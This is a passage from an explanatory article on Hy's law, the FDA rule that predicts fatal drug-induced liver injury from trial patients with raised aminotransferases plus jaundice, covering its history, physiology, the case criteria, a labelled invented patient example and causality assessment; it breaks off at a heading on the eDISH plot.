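# Hy's law: predicting rare fatal liver injury from laboratory precursors, and whether AI evaluation can do the same

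## Why trials rarely show a drug's fatal liver injuries

Drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies use a rule called Hy's law to judge from clinical trials whether a new drug will cause fatal liver injury once many people take it. If a few trial patients develop both liver-cell damage and jaundice, and nothing except the drug explains it, the drug is likely to kill some later users or leave them needing a liver transplant. Roughly one death or transplant is expected for every ten patients who develop both conditions. The rule is named after Hyman "Hy" Zimmerman (1914–1999), an American physician who specialised in liver injury caused by drugs.

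Drug-induced liver injury (DILI) ranges from a silent change in a blood test to liver failure. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance to companies on testing new drugs, defines severe DILI as irreversible liver failure that kills the patient or requires a transplant. It also names DILI as the most frequent single cause of safety withdrawals over the previous fifty years. *Performance of preclinical models in predicting drug-induced liver injury in humans* (2021) attributes about 22% of drug failures in clinical trials, and one in three withdrawals over adverse reactions, to liver toxicity. The withdrawals are puzzling because each of those drugs had already gone through animal tests and trials in people.

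### What the liver tests measure

Investigators in an early trial typically draw blood every two to four weeks and run four liver tests. Two of the tests measure alanine aminotransferase (ALT) and aspartate aminotransferase (AST), enzymes that leak into the blood from damaged liver cells. These enzymes are called aminotransferases, or transaminases. Heart muscle, skeletal muscle and the gut also contain them, so a raised level does not always come from the liver, and doctors first used the tests to diagnose heart attacks. ALT is somewhat more specific to the liver than AST.

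A high ALT is evidence that liver cells are being injured, but it gives a doctor little information about whether the liver still works. In *How can 'Hy's law' help the clinician?* (2006), Senior, a gastroenterologist at FDA, pointed out that the common name for these tests, "liver function tests", is a mistake. Senior explained that the enzyme level depends on how fast injured cells release the enzymes and how fast the body breaks them down, neither of which is a job the liver does for the body.

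Bilirubin, the third test, does measure liver function. (So does clotting time, since the liver makes several of the proteins that clot blood.) Bilirubin is a yellow pigment that the liver takes out of the blood, makes soluble in water and passes into the bile. When the liver fails to clear it, it builds up and causes jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes. But a gallstone in the bile duct can also cause jaundice, even when the liver cells are largely intact. The fourth test therefore measures alkaline phosphatase (ALP), an enzyme whose rise suggests blocked or impaired bile flow. High aminotransferases without a matching rise in ALP point to hepatocellular injury, meaning damage mainly to the liver cells. Most severe DILI begins this way. Injury that mainly impairs bile flow, called cholestatic injury, usually reverses once the patient stops the drug, though some cases have been fatal.

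Laboratories differ in their normal ranges, so doctors express results as multiples of the upper limit of normal (ULN). If a laboratory's upper limit for ALT is 40 units per litre, a reading of 120 is 3×ULN.

### Injury that depends on the patient

Some chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride and chloroform, poison any liver at a high enough dose. A drug that behaved like them would rarely reach a large trial, because the company would see the damage in animals and drop it. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is unusual among marketed drugs in having this kind of toxicity. It injures animals as well as people, and the injury clearly depends on the dose.

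Most drugs that have caused severe DILI injure a few susceptible people at doses that nearly everyone else tolerates, without a clear relation to dose. Toxicologists call this idiosyncratic injury. The cause presumably lies in the patient's genes, medical history or both, but when FDA wrote its guidance, nobody had found a characteristic that reliably identified the people at risk.

Animal tests are poor at detecting idiosyncratic liver injury. Toxicologists can test only a few dozen animals, so they compensate by giving them far more of the drug than a patient would take. This method relies on more drug causing more damage in every animal, so it doesn't work when the damage depends on a rare susceptibility. A few dozen healthy animals may not include a susceptible one, and their species may not share the susceptibility with humans at all. Tests in rodents, dogs and monkeys identify only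 about half of the compounds that are toxic to human livers, and the idiosyncratic ones are the hardest to catch. Drugs known to cause idiosyncratic injury in people overlap little with drugs that injure animal livers, even at concentrations well above human exposure, according to the review *Microphysiological Models for Mechanistic-Based Prediction of Idiosyncratic DILI* (2023).

Dose-finding studies in people have the same weakness. Investigators gradually raise the dose in small groups and watch for side effects, but a higher dose does little to reveal the injury if no one in the group is susceptible to it. The injury also tends to take at least a few weeks to appear, and by then many early studies have finished.

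### Three thousand patients and an injury in one of ten thousand

That leaves the large trials before approval, which are usually too small to show fatal liver injuries. A typical application to market a drug covers 1,000 to 3,000 people who took it. Most drugs that companies have withdrawn because of liver toxicity caused death or transplant in about 1 in 10,000 users or fewer.

Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000. Each patient then has a 0.9999 chance of escaping severe DILI, and the chance that all 3,000 escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 0.74. So roughly three times in four, a trial programme of the largest usual size would record no case at all. The same calculation for other rates and sizes gives these chances of seeing no case:

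| True rate of severe DILI | 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 98% | 94% | 82% |

If a drug causes liver injury that leads to death or a transplant in 1 in 10,000 patients, a company would need to test it on about 6,900 patients for an even chance of seeing at least one case, and on about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If a million people then took the approved drug, about a hundred would die or need a transplant.

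These figures overstate how well trials detect fatal liver injuries. They assume that every patient takes the drug for long enough to be at risk, but many trials are short. They also assume that nobody intervenes, but trial doctors stop the drug when a patient's liver tests deteriorate, which protects the patient and may prevent the case that would have revealed the danger. Even if one patient's liver did fail, the cause could be disputed, because DILI can resemble almost any other liver disease and no finding, not even a biopsy, proves that a drug was responsible. Doctors diagnose it by excluding viral hepatitis, alcohol, gallstones and other drugs, and with only one case a company can usually point to another possible cause.

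### Why raised enzymes are not enough

Mild liver abnormalities are much more common in trials than fatal injuries, but counting them doesn't reliably identify the dangerous drugs. Most are raised aminotransferases in patients who feel well. Drugs that later prove severely toxic nearly always cause more rises above 3×ULN than a placebo or comparison drug does, at least when patients take them for more than a short course. Many drugs that don't cause severe liver injury also raise aminotransferases this much. FDA lists aspirin, heparin and the cholesterol-lowering statins among them, but its most striking example is tacrine.

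Tacrine, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, raised aminotransferases in up to half of the patients who took it. Watkins and colleagues (1994), including Zimmerman, analysed 2,446 patients from its trials. ALT passed 3×ULN in about a quarter of them and 20×ULN in 2%. The first rise above 3×ULN came after 50 days on average. Every rise reversed when the patient stopped the drug, and no patient developed liver injury with jaundice or died of liver injury. Of 145 patients who stopped because of a rise above 3×ULN and later tried tacrine again, 127 (88%) were able to return to long-term treatment. Their livers had adapted, so the good outcomes may not have been due only to careful doctors. FDA does not count tacrine as a cause of severe DILI.

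The tuberculosis drug isoniazid raises aminotransferases in about 20% of patients, less than half the proportion for tacrine, according to FDA's *Premarketing Evaluation of Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2007). Most of those patients also recover, many while still taking the drug, but a small fraction develop liver failure. Ranking the two drugs by how often they raise enzymes would therefore wrongly make tacrine look more dangerous. Counting only very high readings helps somewhat, but not enough, because tacrine produced those too.

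A screening test for a rare harm has to be extremely specific, meaning that it almost never gives a positive result when the harm is absent. *Evolution of the Food and Drug Administration Approach to Liver Safety Assessment* (Senior, 2014) gives the example of a test that detects every case of drug-induced liver injury (DILI) and wrongly flags only 5% of people without it. If 100,000 people took the test and 1 in 1,000 had DILI, it would detect all 100 cases but also flag 4,995 people without DILI, so about 98% of the positive results would be wrong. For more than 90% of them to be right, the test could flag no more than about 1 unaffected person in 10,000, and Senior knew of no single marker that came close to that.

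As with patients, it is hard to identify the dangerous drugs from raised enzymes alone, because many drugs raise enzymes but few cause fatal liver injury. Hy's law adds a test of liver function by counting only patients who have both liver cell injury and raised bilirubin.

### From a remark about patients to a rule about drugs

Zimmerman, a clinician who worked for some fifty years in the US veterans' hospital system, drew the idea from his own cases, cases on which other doctors consulted him, and published reports. In a 1968 lecture and in both editions of his textbook (1978 and 1999), he warned that "drug-induced hepatocellular jaundice is a serious lesion", and that 10 to 50% of patients with it die. He gave no threshold for either the enzymes or the bilirubin.

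Zimmerman had observed that patients in this condition may well die. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, applied this to judging drugs. If at least a tenth of such patients die, a drug that causes even a few such cases in its trials will probably kill people once it is on the market, even if no one died in the trials. The "one-tenth" in Hy's law is the bottom of Zimmerman's range.

Accounts of the name's origin differ slightly. Reuben's 2008 talk at an FDA conference, *Hy's Law Explained*, dates Temple's coinage to the 1980s. Senior places its first public use in April 1999, at a course on drugs and the liver for about 325 FDA reviewers. Both may be right, since Temple had by then been applying the idea for more than twenty years. The course was a response to two drugs that FDA had approved in 1997 and that soon began to cause fatal liver failure. It was also Zimmerman's last public appearance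 before his death that July. In 2006 Senior wrote that Zimmerman had not disagreed with Temple's use of the name, but by 2014 he recalled that Zimmerman had objected to the name while accepting the principle. Reuben would have preferred "Hy's Hypothesis", which had some merit, since as late as 2006 Senior himself conceded that extensive data analysis had yet to validate the rule firmly and that nobody had defined it exactly.

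Senior did much to make the idea routine practice. From January 2000 he worked full time on suspected liver injuries in the trials of drugs under review, and the 1999 course grew into a series of annual conferences that brought in companies and academic specialists. An FDA working group set out the rule in the 2007 concept paper, marked as not for implementation. FDA then issued a draft guidance, followed by the final version in July 2009. The guidance gives the numbers that Zimmerman had left out: aminotransferases of at least 3×ULN and bilirubin above 2×ULN. It is not binding, so companies may propose another approach.

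FDA has not replaced its July 2009 guidance on drug-induced liver injury, which its website still listed as final at the end of February 2026. A revision once seemed likely, because Senior expected periodic updates and FDA considered reopening the text, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *FDA Open To Revising Guidance On Drug-Induced Liver Injury*. A newer draft, covered in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA drafts guidance on assessing impact of hepatic impairment on drug PK/PD*, addresses the different subject of how people with impaired livers absorb and clear drugs.

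The FDA still uses the rule daily. *Emerging Tools to Support DILI Assessment in Clinical Trials*, by Amirzadegan, Tesfaldet and colleagues (2025), most of them FDA staff, treats one or two Hy's law cases as a reliable sign of deaths to come. The paper focuses on trials whose patients start with abnormal liver tests. Such trials are becoming more common as companies develop drugs for liver disease, and a patient in one may exceed both thresholds before taking the first dose. To apply the rule there, researchers would have to redefine a Hy's law case for each disease and then measure how many patients who meet the new definition die. Amirzadegan and colleagues knew of no chronic liver disease for which anyone had done either.

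## Why liver-cell damage with jaundice is a warning

Fatal drug-induced liver injury usually develops in stages. The drug, or a substance the body makes from it, stresses liver cells, and some of them die and leak ALT into the blood. In most patients the damage then stops, even if they go on taking the drug. In a few it spreads until the liver cannot clear bilirubin fast enough, and they become jaundiced. Some of these patients then stop making enough clotting factors, and in the last stage their brain function fails. A patient with both liver-cell damage and jaundice is therefore already past the point where most people's injuries stop. (Some drugs kill by another route, as fialuridine did by destroying cells' capacity to produce energy.)

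Doctors can follow most of these stages with blood tests and by examining the patient. Researchers have had to infer the earliest stage, which occurs inside the cell, and they still don't know why the damage spreads in only a few people.

### How a drug raises ALT

The liver is vulnerable because it processes most drugs. Its enzymes, mainly a family called cytochrome P450, turn fat-soluble drugs into water-soluble products that the body can excrete. Some of these products are chemically reactive and can attach to proteins in liver cells, cause oxidative stress (damage by reactive forms of oxygen) or disrupt the mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy.

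Jee, Sernoskie and Uetrecht (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, think that reactive products start most idiosyncratic injuries, but they call the evidence circumstantial. The anaesthetics halothane and isoflurane fit this idea. They have similar structures, but isoflurane forms far fewer reactive products and is less likely to injure the liver. A comparison described in *Microphysiological Models for Mechanistic-Based Prediction of Idiosyncratic DILI* fits less well. It found that the formation of reactive products and their binding to proteins did not distinguish nine drugs that are toxic to the liver from nine that are not.

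The next step, from injured cells to a raised ALT, is much better established, although some details are missing. Smith, Ropella and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Contrasting model mechanisms of alanine aminotransferase (ALT) release* that nobody had tested experimentally how ALT gets out of cells, although doctors often assume that it leaks out of dying ones. A given ALT level also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of dead cells. Cells that burst release more of the enzyme than cells that break themselves down in an orderly way, and people differ in how much ALT their cells contain and how long it stays in the blood.

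A very high ALT can therefore come from a small injury. Watkins (2020), in *Quantitative Systems Toxicology Approaches to Understand and Predict Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, describes healthy volunteers who received one injection of a possible treatment for radiation sickness. Their ALT reached as much as 1,000 units per litre, more than 20×ULN, and then fell quickly. Researchers used DILIsym, a computer simulation of the liver, to estimate cell loss from these readings, and the worst-affected volunteer had lost less than 5%. (Watkins, who also led the tacrine analysis, has a financial interest in the company behind DILIsym.)

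Living liver donors show the opposite combination. *Analysis of complications in hepatic right lobe living donors* reports an average peak ALT of only 354 units per litre in people who had donated the larger part of their liver. Surgeons had removed most of the missing cells from the body, so those cells could not leak ALT into the blood.

### Why the injury usually stops

Doctors call it adaptation when raised enzymes return to normal while the patient is still taking the drug. In *CSH guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of drug-induced liver injury*, Chinese liver specialists divide people who take a potentially toxic drug into three groups: tolerators, who show no injury; adaptors, whose mild injury resolves during treatment; and non-adaptors, who develop clinically significant injury.

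Adaptation is common even with drugs that can cause severe liver injury, as isoniazid and the anticoagulant ximelagatran did. FDA reports that ALT rose above 3×ULN in 531 patients taking ximelagatran in long-term trials. Of these, 39% stayed on the drug to the end of the trial and the rest stopped. ALT fell below 2×ULN in almost all patients in both groups, though faster in those who stopped. Eighteen patients resumed the drug after their ALT had returned to normal, and ALT rose again in only two.

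Adaptation is well established, because doctors can watch enzyme levels fall, but how it happens is less clear. Liver cells under oxidative stress can strengthen their chemical defences, and cells short of energy can make more mitochondria. Surviving cells also divide to replace dead ones. DILIsym includes all of these responses, but *Idiosyncratic DILI*, a review, notes that researchers have rarely studied adaptation in detail, except in small groups of trial patients.

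### Why adaptation may fail

The leading explanation for most idiosyncratic cases is an immune attack. On this account, a drug or its reactive product attaches to a protein in the liver, and immune cells treat the altered protein as foreign. Stressed or dying cells also release molecules that act as danger signals and help start the attack.

Whether the immune system reacts may depend partly on a person's HLA genes, which determine the molecules that display protein fragments to immune cells. According to Uetrecht (2019), in *Mechanistic Studies of Idiosyncratic DILI*, the strongest evidence for the immune account is that certain drugs more often injure people with certain HLA types. *HLA Alleles Influence the Clinical Signature of Amoxicillin-Clavulanate Hepatotoxicity* gives an example involving a common antibiotic combination. Among 19 patients with hepatocellular injury and bilirubin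 above 2×ULN, the odds of carrying one HLA variant were six times those in the comparison group. With so few patients, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 2 to 17). Even if the true figure is six, a doctor could not use the variant to predict who will be injured, because the injury is so rare that nearly all carriers would never have it.

The immune account also suggests why most people adapt. The immune system normally refrains from attacking the body's own tissues, which immunologists call tolerance, and the liver may be protected in the same way. Mak and Uetrecht (2017), in *Immune mechanisms of idiosyncratic drug-induced liver injury*, reasoned that if tolerance protects most patients, animals with weakened tolerance should develop a similar injury. Such experiments have produced promising animal models, where earlier attempts had failed. Indirect evidence in people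 comes from the cancer drug ipilimumab, which removes a brake on immune cells and has caused hepatitis and liver failure in some patients, according to Ortega-Alonso, Stephens and colleagues (2016), in *Case Characterization, Clinical Features and Risk Factors in Drug-Induced Liver Injury*. They also report more severe injuries in Spanish patients genetically disposed to produce less interleukin-10, a protein that restrains the immune system.

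Other researchers put more weight on direct damage to the cell. Some drugs interfere with mitochondria, and an analysis of 124 compounds found a strong association between mitochondrial damage and the risk of idiosyncratic injury. Other drugs block the pump that moves bile acids out of liver cells, so the acids build up to toxic levels. The diabetes drug troglitazone may do both and also form reactive products.

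These explanations are compatible, since direct damage could stress cells enough to provoke an immune attack. They are also hard to tell apart. Many injuries appear only after weeks or months, which suggests an immune attack, but DILIsym reproduced troglitazone's delay of several months without simulating that kind of attack. Devarbhavi and Andrade concluded in their 2025 review, *Natural History of Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury and Prognostic Models*, that it is still largely unknown why some patients progress.

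### How much damage it takes to cause jaundice

A healthy liver can clear far more bilirubin than the body normally produces, so damage to liver cells must be extensive before bilirubin rises. The FDA reasons that even a mild rise, to just above twice the upper limit of normal, reflects so much damage that some patients may not recover.

Estimates of how much liver-cell damage it takes to raise bilirubin differ widely. In DILIsym, bilirubin passes 2×ULN when fewer than 70% of the liver's cells are still viable. This figure comes from biopsies of people who had taken acetaminophen overdoses, so it may not hold for idiosyncratic injury.

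Liver donors appear to have an even larger reserve. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical Factors Affecting the Rate of Liver Regeneration in Living Donors*, studied 54 donors after surgeons removed the right side of their livers. Nine kept just under 30% of their original liver volume, and their bilirubin peaked at 3.0 mg/dL on average. The other 45 kept a median of 37%, and their bilirubin peaked at 2.3 mg/dL. The upper limit of normal is usually a little over 1 mg/dL, so donors who had lost about two-thirds of their liver had bilirubin only about two to three times that limit. None of the donors developed liver failure.

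The donors may have had more reserve than a patient with DILI would. The surgical team had selected them for their health, and their remaining liver cells were undamaged, whereas a drug can leave surviving cells working poorly. But on either estimate, jaundice caused by liver-cell damage means a large part of the organ has stopped working.

The donors' recovery also shows that losing this much liver need not be fatal. They lost the tissue all at once, and within a week their livers had grown back to about 56% of the original volume. A patient with DILI may keep losing cells, and the remaining margin is not large. According to *The biochemistry of acetaminophen hepatotoxicity and rescue*, the liver usually fails when only about 30% of its cells still function. In the other group of donors, one person who kept only 26% of their liver and had an undiagnosed inflammatory fatty liver disease died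 of liver failure, despite a transplant.

Tissue from patients with liver failure also suggests that the outcome depends on both cell loss and regrowth. Devarbhavi and Andrade cite a study of 74 patients with acute liver failure or severe liver impairment, at least a third of whom had DILI. Those who survived without a transplant had lost fewer liver cells than the others, and more of their mature cells were dividing.

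Even if a patient with this kind of jaundice recovers, the case shows that the drug can overcome the liver's adaptation and disable much of the organ, which tacrine did not do in its trials. This supports Temple's inference that such a drug will probably kill some later users, but physiology alone is not enough to predict what proportion of patients with this kind of jaundice will die.

### Jaundice from blocked bile flow

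Oral contraceptives and anabolic steroids can cause nearly pure cholestatic injury, with jaundice but little or no rise in aminotransferases and no dead cells in a biopsy. In these cases jaundice is not evidence that the patient has lost much working liver, so the outlook is usually better.

Doctors distinguish the two kinds of injury with a ratio called R, which is ALT divided by ALP, each expressed as a multiple of its upper limit of normal (ULN). An R of 5 or more indicates hepatocellular injury, 2 or less indicates cholestatic injury, and anything in between indicates mixed injury. A patient with ALT at 12×ULN and ALP at 1.5×ULN has an R of 8, so the injury is hepatocellular.

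Ortega-Alonso and colleagues report that 9% of patients with hepatocellular injury in the US registry of the Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network died of liver disease or received a transplant, compared with 4% of those with cholestatic injury. These figures include patients without jaundice. Hepatocellular injuries made up 54% of the registry's cases but account for about 90% of liver failure caused by drugs, according to Devarbhavi and Andrade. Cholestatic injury is more likely to persist, with 31% of the US cases unresolved after six months, compared with 13% of hepatocellular cases. In rare cases the bile ducts disappear, and permanent scarring can follow.

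The better outlook applies to injuries that are cholestatic from the start. A hepatocellular injury often becomes more cholestatic as it progresses, and by the time of a transplant the blood tests typically show a cholestatic pattern. Doctors classify the injury from the first blood test after it begins, because a later test could make a dangerous hepatocellular injury look like the milder cholestatic kind.

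### From raised ALT to liver failure

Bilirubin usually starts to rise a few days to weeks after ALT does. The delay makes sense because cells can leak ALT as soon as they are damaged, while bilirubin builds up only after the liver has used up its spare capacity.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Alanine Aminotransferase and Bilirubin Dynamic Evolution Pattern as a Novel Model*, examined this timing in 604 patients at a Beijing hospital. They grouped the patients by whether ALT reached 3×ULN, whether bilirubin reached 2.5×ULN, and how far apart in time the two peaks were.

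| Pattern | Patients | Acute liver failure | Liver-related death or transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised ALT only | 130 | 0% | 0% |
| Both raised, peaks less than 3 days apart | 228 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Both raised, peaks 3 or more days apart | 221 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Raised bilirubin only | 25 | 8.0% | 8.0% |

In patients with widely separated peaks, median ALT was already near its highest level when the injury began, but median bilirubin then rose by about three-quarters. When the peaks were close together, bilirubin barely rose after the start. ALT at the start did not differ significantly between patients who later developed liver failure and those who did not, but bilirubin and clotting time did. This supports the idea that loss of liver function matters more than enzyme levels. The gap between the peaks is less useful for prediction, because a doctor can recognise it only after bilirubin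 has continued to rise. The patients were also unusual, since about 80% had taken herbal products or dietary supplements, alone or with conventional drugs.

Liver injury can continue after a patient stops taking the drug, and FDA warns that test results and symptoms can worsen for several days or even weeks. This has several plausible causes, though researchers have not established how much each contributes. Dying cells activate immune cells in the liver, which release signals that keep the inflammation going. In some patients the injury resembles autoimmune hepatitis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the liver, and it may sustain itself without the drug. The liver can also keep losing function while its cells die faster than new ones grow.

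If the liver goes on failing, it makes too few clotting factors and blood takes longer to clot. Encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function that can progress from confusion to coma, usually comes last. Idiosyncratic injury tends to reach this stage over days and weeks, more slowly than an acetaminophen overdose. Among patients whose livers failed on troglitazone, the time from jaundice to encephalopathy, transplant or death averaged 24 days. By this stage, bilirubin is typically very high but aminotransferases are only modestly raised, so a falling ALT can mean either that the liver is recovering or that few cells are left to leak the enzyme. In five large groups of patients with drug-induced acute liver failure in the United States and India, only 27 to 37% survived without a transplant.

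## How a Hy's law case is found and confirmed

Because trial doctors stop the drug early, what they usually have to judge is a run of abnormal blood tests in a patient who goes on to recover. FDA gives three components for deciding whether such tests amount to a Hy's law case:

1. ALT or AST rises to at least 3×ULN in a larger share of the patients taking the drug than of those taking a placebo or a comparison drug that does not harm the liver.
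2. At least one of the patients with such a rise also has bilirubin above 2×ULN, without a raised ALP at the start.
3. Doctors can find no other explanation for the combination, such as viral hepatitis, an existing liver disease or another drug.

The first component applies to the whole trial and helps rule out coincidence, because drugs that cause severe liver injury nearly always cause an excess of mild liver enzyme rises too. FDA had no good data on how large that excess should be.

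The second component identifies potential Hy's law cases, and the third determines which of them count. Senior traces the thresholds of 3×ULN and 2×ULN, which were not derived from data, to a 1978 conference where experts agreed to call such values markedly abnormal. FDA chose low thresholds to miss few real cases, so doctors must rule out many false positives.

### From a blood test to a report

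In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman joins a trial of a new arthritis drug in which 1,500 patients take the drug and 1,500 take a placebo. Her results are given as multiples of the upper limit of normal (ULN).

| Date | ALT | AST | ALP | Bilirubin | What the trial doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Gives the first dose |
| 28 April | 4.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Calls her back for a repeat test |
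| 30 April | 6.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Begins close observation |
| 4 May | 11 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | Stops the drug |
| 11 May | 16 | 12 | 1.1 | 2.4 | Reports a potential Hy's law case |
| 18 May | 12 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 4.5 | Keeps testing |
| 15 June | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Keeps testing |
| 20 July | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Ends the follow-up |

She feels well on 28 April, and the test is routine. When ALT or AST passes 3×ULN, the FDA recommends repeating all four liver tests within 48 to 72 hours. Aminotransferases can rise and fall within days, so if a repeat test two weeks later were normal, the doctor might wrongly conclude that the first reading was an error. Two weeks could also be too long to wait if the first reading was an early sign of severe injury.

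The repeat test shows that her ALT is still rising. The doctor now tests her two or three times a week, asks about symptoms, alcohol and other medicines, and starts looking for other causes. The harder decision is whether to stop the drug. FDA suggests considering it if any of these applies:

- ALT or AST is above 8×ULN.
- ALT or AST stays above 5×ULN for more than two weeks.
- ALT or AST is above 3×ULN, and either bilirubin is above 2×ULN or the INR, a standardised measure of clotting time, is above 1.5.
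- ALT or AST is above 3×ULN, and the patient develops fatigue, nausea, vomiting, pain in the upper right abdomen, fever, a rash or a high count of eosinophils (white blood cells involved in allergic reactions).

None of these applies on 30 April. FDA advises against stopping automatically at 3×ULN because most people adapt, and a trial that stops the drug at the first mild rise cannot show whether its patients would have adapted. Continuing the drug requires frequent testing, so FDA would want it stopped if the doctor could not monitor her closely. FDA acknowledged that no prospective study had systematically evaluated its stopping thresholds, which it offered as close to what doctors already did.

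By 4 May her ALT has passed 8×ULN and the doctor stops the drug. Her bilirubin is still only slightly raised, so she is not yet a potential Hy's law case. She becomes one a week later, when her bilirubin reaches 2.4×ULN. FDA asks for a prompt report, as for any serious and unexpected adverse event, before the doctor has finished looking for other causes. The search may take weeks, and other patients in the trial are still taking the drug.

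The doctor continues testing until the results return to normal. This protects the patient and helps identify the cause, because a second rise while she is off the drug would suggest an underlying liver disease. Meanwhile, the trial's statisticians find that ALT or AST has reached 3×ULN in 45 patients on the drug and 12 on placebo. The first two components of Hy's law are now met.

### Ruling out other causes

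Early hepatocellular DILI looks the same as acute hepatitis A or B, so the doctor needs blood tests for the viruses. FDA also lists hepatitis C, and hepatitis E for patients who live in or have visited countries where it is common. An ultrasound scan can show gallstones or a blocked bile duct. If heart failure or very low blood pressure has starved the liver of oxygen, aminotransferases may rise above 10,000 units per litre, and the patient's history usually explains why. In alcoholic hepatitis, AST is typically higher than ALT, often more than twice as high, but this patient's AST has stayed below her ALT.

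Other medicines are harder to exclude, because the doctor depends on what the patient remembers and is willing to say. FDA warns that trial patients may not mention acetaminophen, herbal products or drugs the trial forbids unless someone asks about them specifically. When the doctor asks this patient, she recalls taking a herbal sleep remedy for a week in April.

Bilirubin can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to liver cell injury. The liver makes bilirubin soluble by attaching a sugar-like molecule to it, a step called conjugation. People with Gilbert syndrome, a harmless inherited condition, conjugate bilirubin slowly, so they have more of the unconjugated form in their blood. The syndrome affects up to 8% of the population, according to *Copper, Iron, Cadmium, and Arsenic, All Generated in the Universe*, so a trial of 3,000 people could include more than 200 who have it. The HIV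 drugs atazanavir and indinavir block the same step. Haemolysis, the breakdown of red blood cells, also raises unconjugated bilirubin by increasing its production. In all these situations, a modest, unrelated rise in ALT is enough to make someone with a working liver a potential Hy's law case.

*Liver Enzyme Elevations in Plasmodium falciparum Volunteer Infection Studies* describes such a patient, a 52-year-old man whom researchers had infected with malaria to test drugs against it. His ALT peaked at 4.7×ULN and his bilirubin at 3.7×ULN. Most of the bilirubin was unconjugated, so the investigators attributed it to haemolysis or impaired conjugation rather than to a failing liver. He also had a fatty liver, gallstones and an undisclosed history of alcohol abuse. Measuring conjugated bilirubin separately is a cheap way to find such cases. In the invented patient, most of the bilirubin is conjugated,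 and her normal level in March also counts against Gilbert syndrome.

In trials of very sick people, other illnesses can explain every potential Hy's law case. *Safety, outcomes, and pharmacokinetics of isavuconazole* reports on 31 children treated for suspected or confirmed fungal infections, three of whom met both thresholds. One had blocked veins in the liver, another had organ failure from septic shock, and the third had a viral infection of the liver. The investigators ruled out Hy's law in all three. These judgments are reasonable but hard to check, since a child with septic shock can also react badly to a drug. Nearly all cases have several possible causes, so Senior objected to reviewers who dismiss a case as "confounded" merely because another cause is possible, and wanted them to estimate which cause was most likely.

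### How experts judge the cause, and how far they agree

Senior sorted these estimates into rough bands of probability. An injury is "probable" DILI if the drug is more than 50% likely to have caused it, "very likely" above 75%, and "almost certain" above 95%. He called an injury "drug-induced" only if it was at least probable. He acknowledged that the percentages are clinical estimates that depend on the doctor's skill and the quality of the record.

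The best evidence on how reliable such estimates are comes from the US Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network, a registry that uses almost the same bands. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Network Causality Assessment* (Hayashi, 2016) describes its procedure. Three liver specialists, one of them from the hospital that enrolled the patient, read the record after six months of follow-up and score it separately. If they disagree, they discuss the case by email and then in a conference call with the network's other specialists. If they still can't agree, the centres vote.

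The specialists often disagree at first. In 250 cases involving a single drug, all three chose the same category 27% of the time. In another 43%, two agreed and the third was one category away. Their weighted kappa was 0.23, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Discussion makes the verdicts more repeatable. The network gave 100 old cases to three new reviewers, typically more than two years after the first verdict. The kappa between the two final verdicts was 0.60, and it was 0.67 among the 51 cases judged after the network began waiting for six months of follow-up. But in 12% of those 51 cases the second verdict crossed the 50% line, usually because the new panel thought the drug was less likely to be responsible.

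A change in 12% of verdicts matters little in a registry with hundreds of patients, but it can matter a great deal in a trial, because FDA regards one Hy's law case as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe injury. If each of two verdicts independently had a 12% chance of changing, a second panel would have about a 23% chance of reversing at least one. A verdict that a second panel would repeat can still be wrong, and nobody can check how often the panels are right because no test can confirm DILI. Hayashi noted that a reviewer in the minority sometimes gives in because the panel has to reach a decision.

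The main alternative is a points system called RUCAM (the Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method), which experts drew up at international consensus meetings. It adds or subtracts points for how soon the injury began, how fast ALT fell after the patient stopped the drug, the patient's age, alcohol use or pregnancy, other drugs, other diseases, the drug's known record, and what happened if the patient took the drug again. Totals can run from −5 to 14, according to *Assessing Hepatoxicity of Drugs & Biologicals*, a set of training slides by an FDA official (Avigan, 2018). A total of 6 to 8 means the drug is a "probable" cause, and a higher total means "highly probable".

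Liu, Luo and Lin (2026), in *A pharmacist-led framework for antibiotic-associated liver injury*, favour an updated version of RUCAM because its explicit rules let others see how the doctor reached a verdict. They cite a count of 81,856 DILI cases that doctors had assessed with RUCAM by mid-2020. Wide use does not show that the scores are correct, however. *RUCAM in Drug and Herb Induced Liver Injury*, which presents the updated version, explains that the developers checked the original against patients whose injury had returned when they took the drug again. Such a recurrence is strong evidence that the drug caused the injury, but Avigan pointed out that there were only a few dozen of these patients.

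Avigan considered RUCAM poorly suited to trials, as the invented patient shows. She earns full points for an injury that began within 90 days and for being over 55. But her ALT did not halve within eight days of its peak, so she does not get full points for recovery. She gets no points for the drug's record of liver injury, because a new drug has none. She could earn points by taking the drug again, but FDA advises against this after a rise above 5×ULN because a second reaction can be sudden and severe. Even a harmless second exposure would prove little, since her liver might have adapted. The European registry in *A new framework for advancing in drug‐induced liver injury research* uses both RUCAM and the judgement of a panel, which overrides the score when the two conflict.

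Three specialists review the invented patient's record in September. Two put the likelihood that the drug was responsible at 75 to 95%. The third, who thinks the herbal remedy might be responsible, puts it at 50 to 74%. After a discussion, they agree on the higher range. Either range makes her a Hy's law case.

### The eDISH plot

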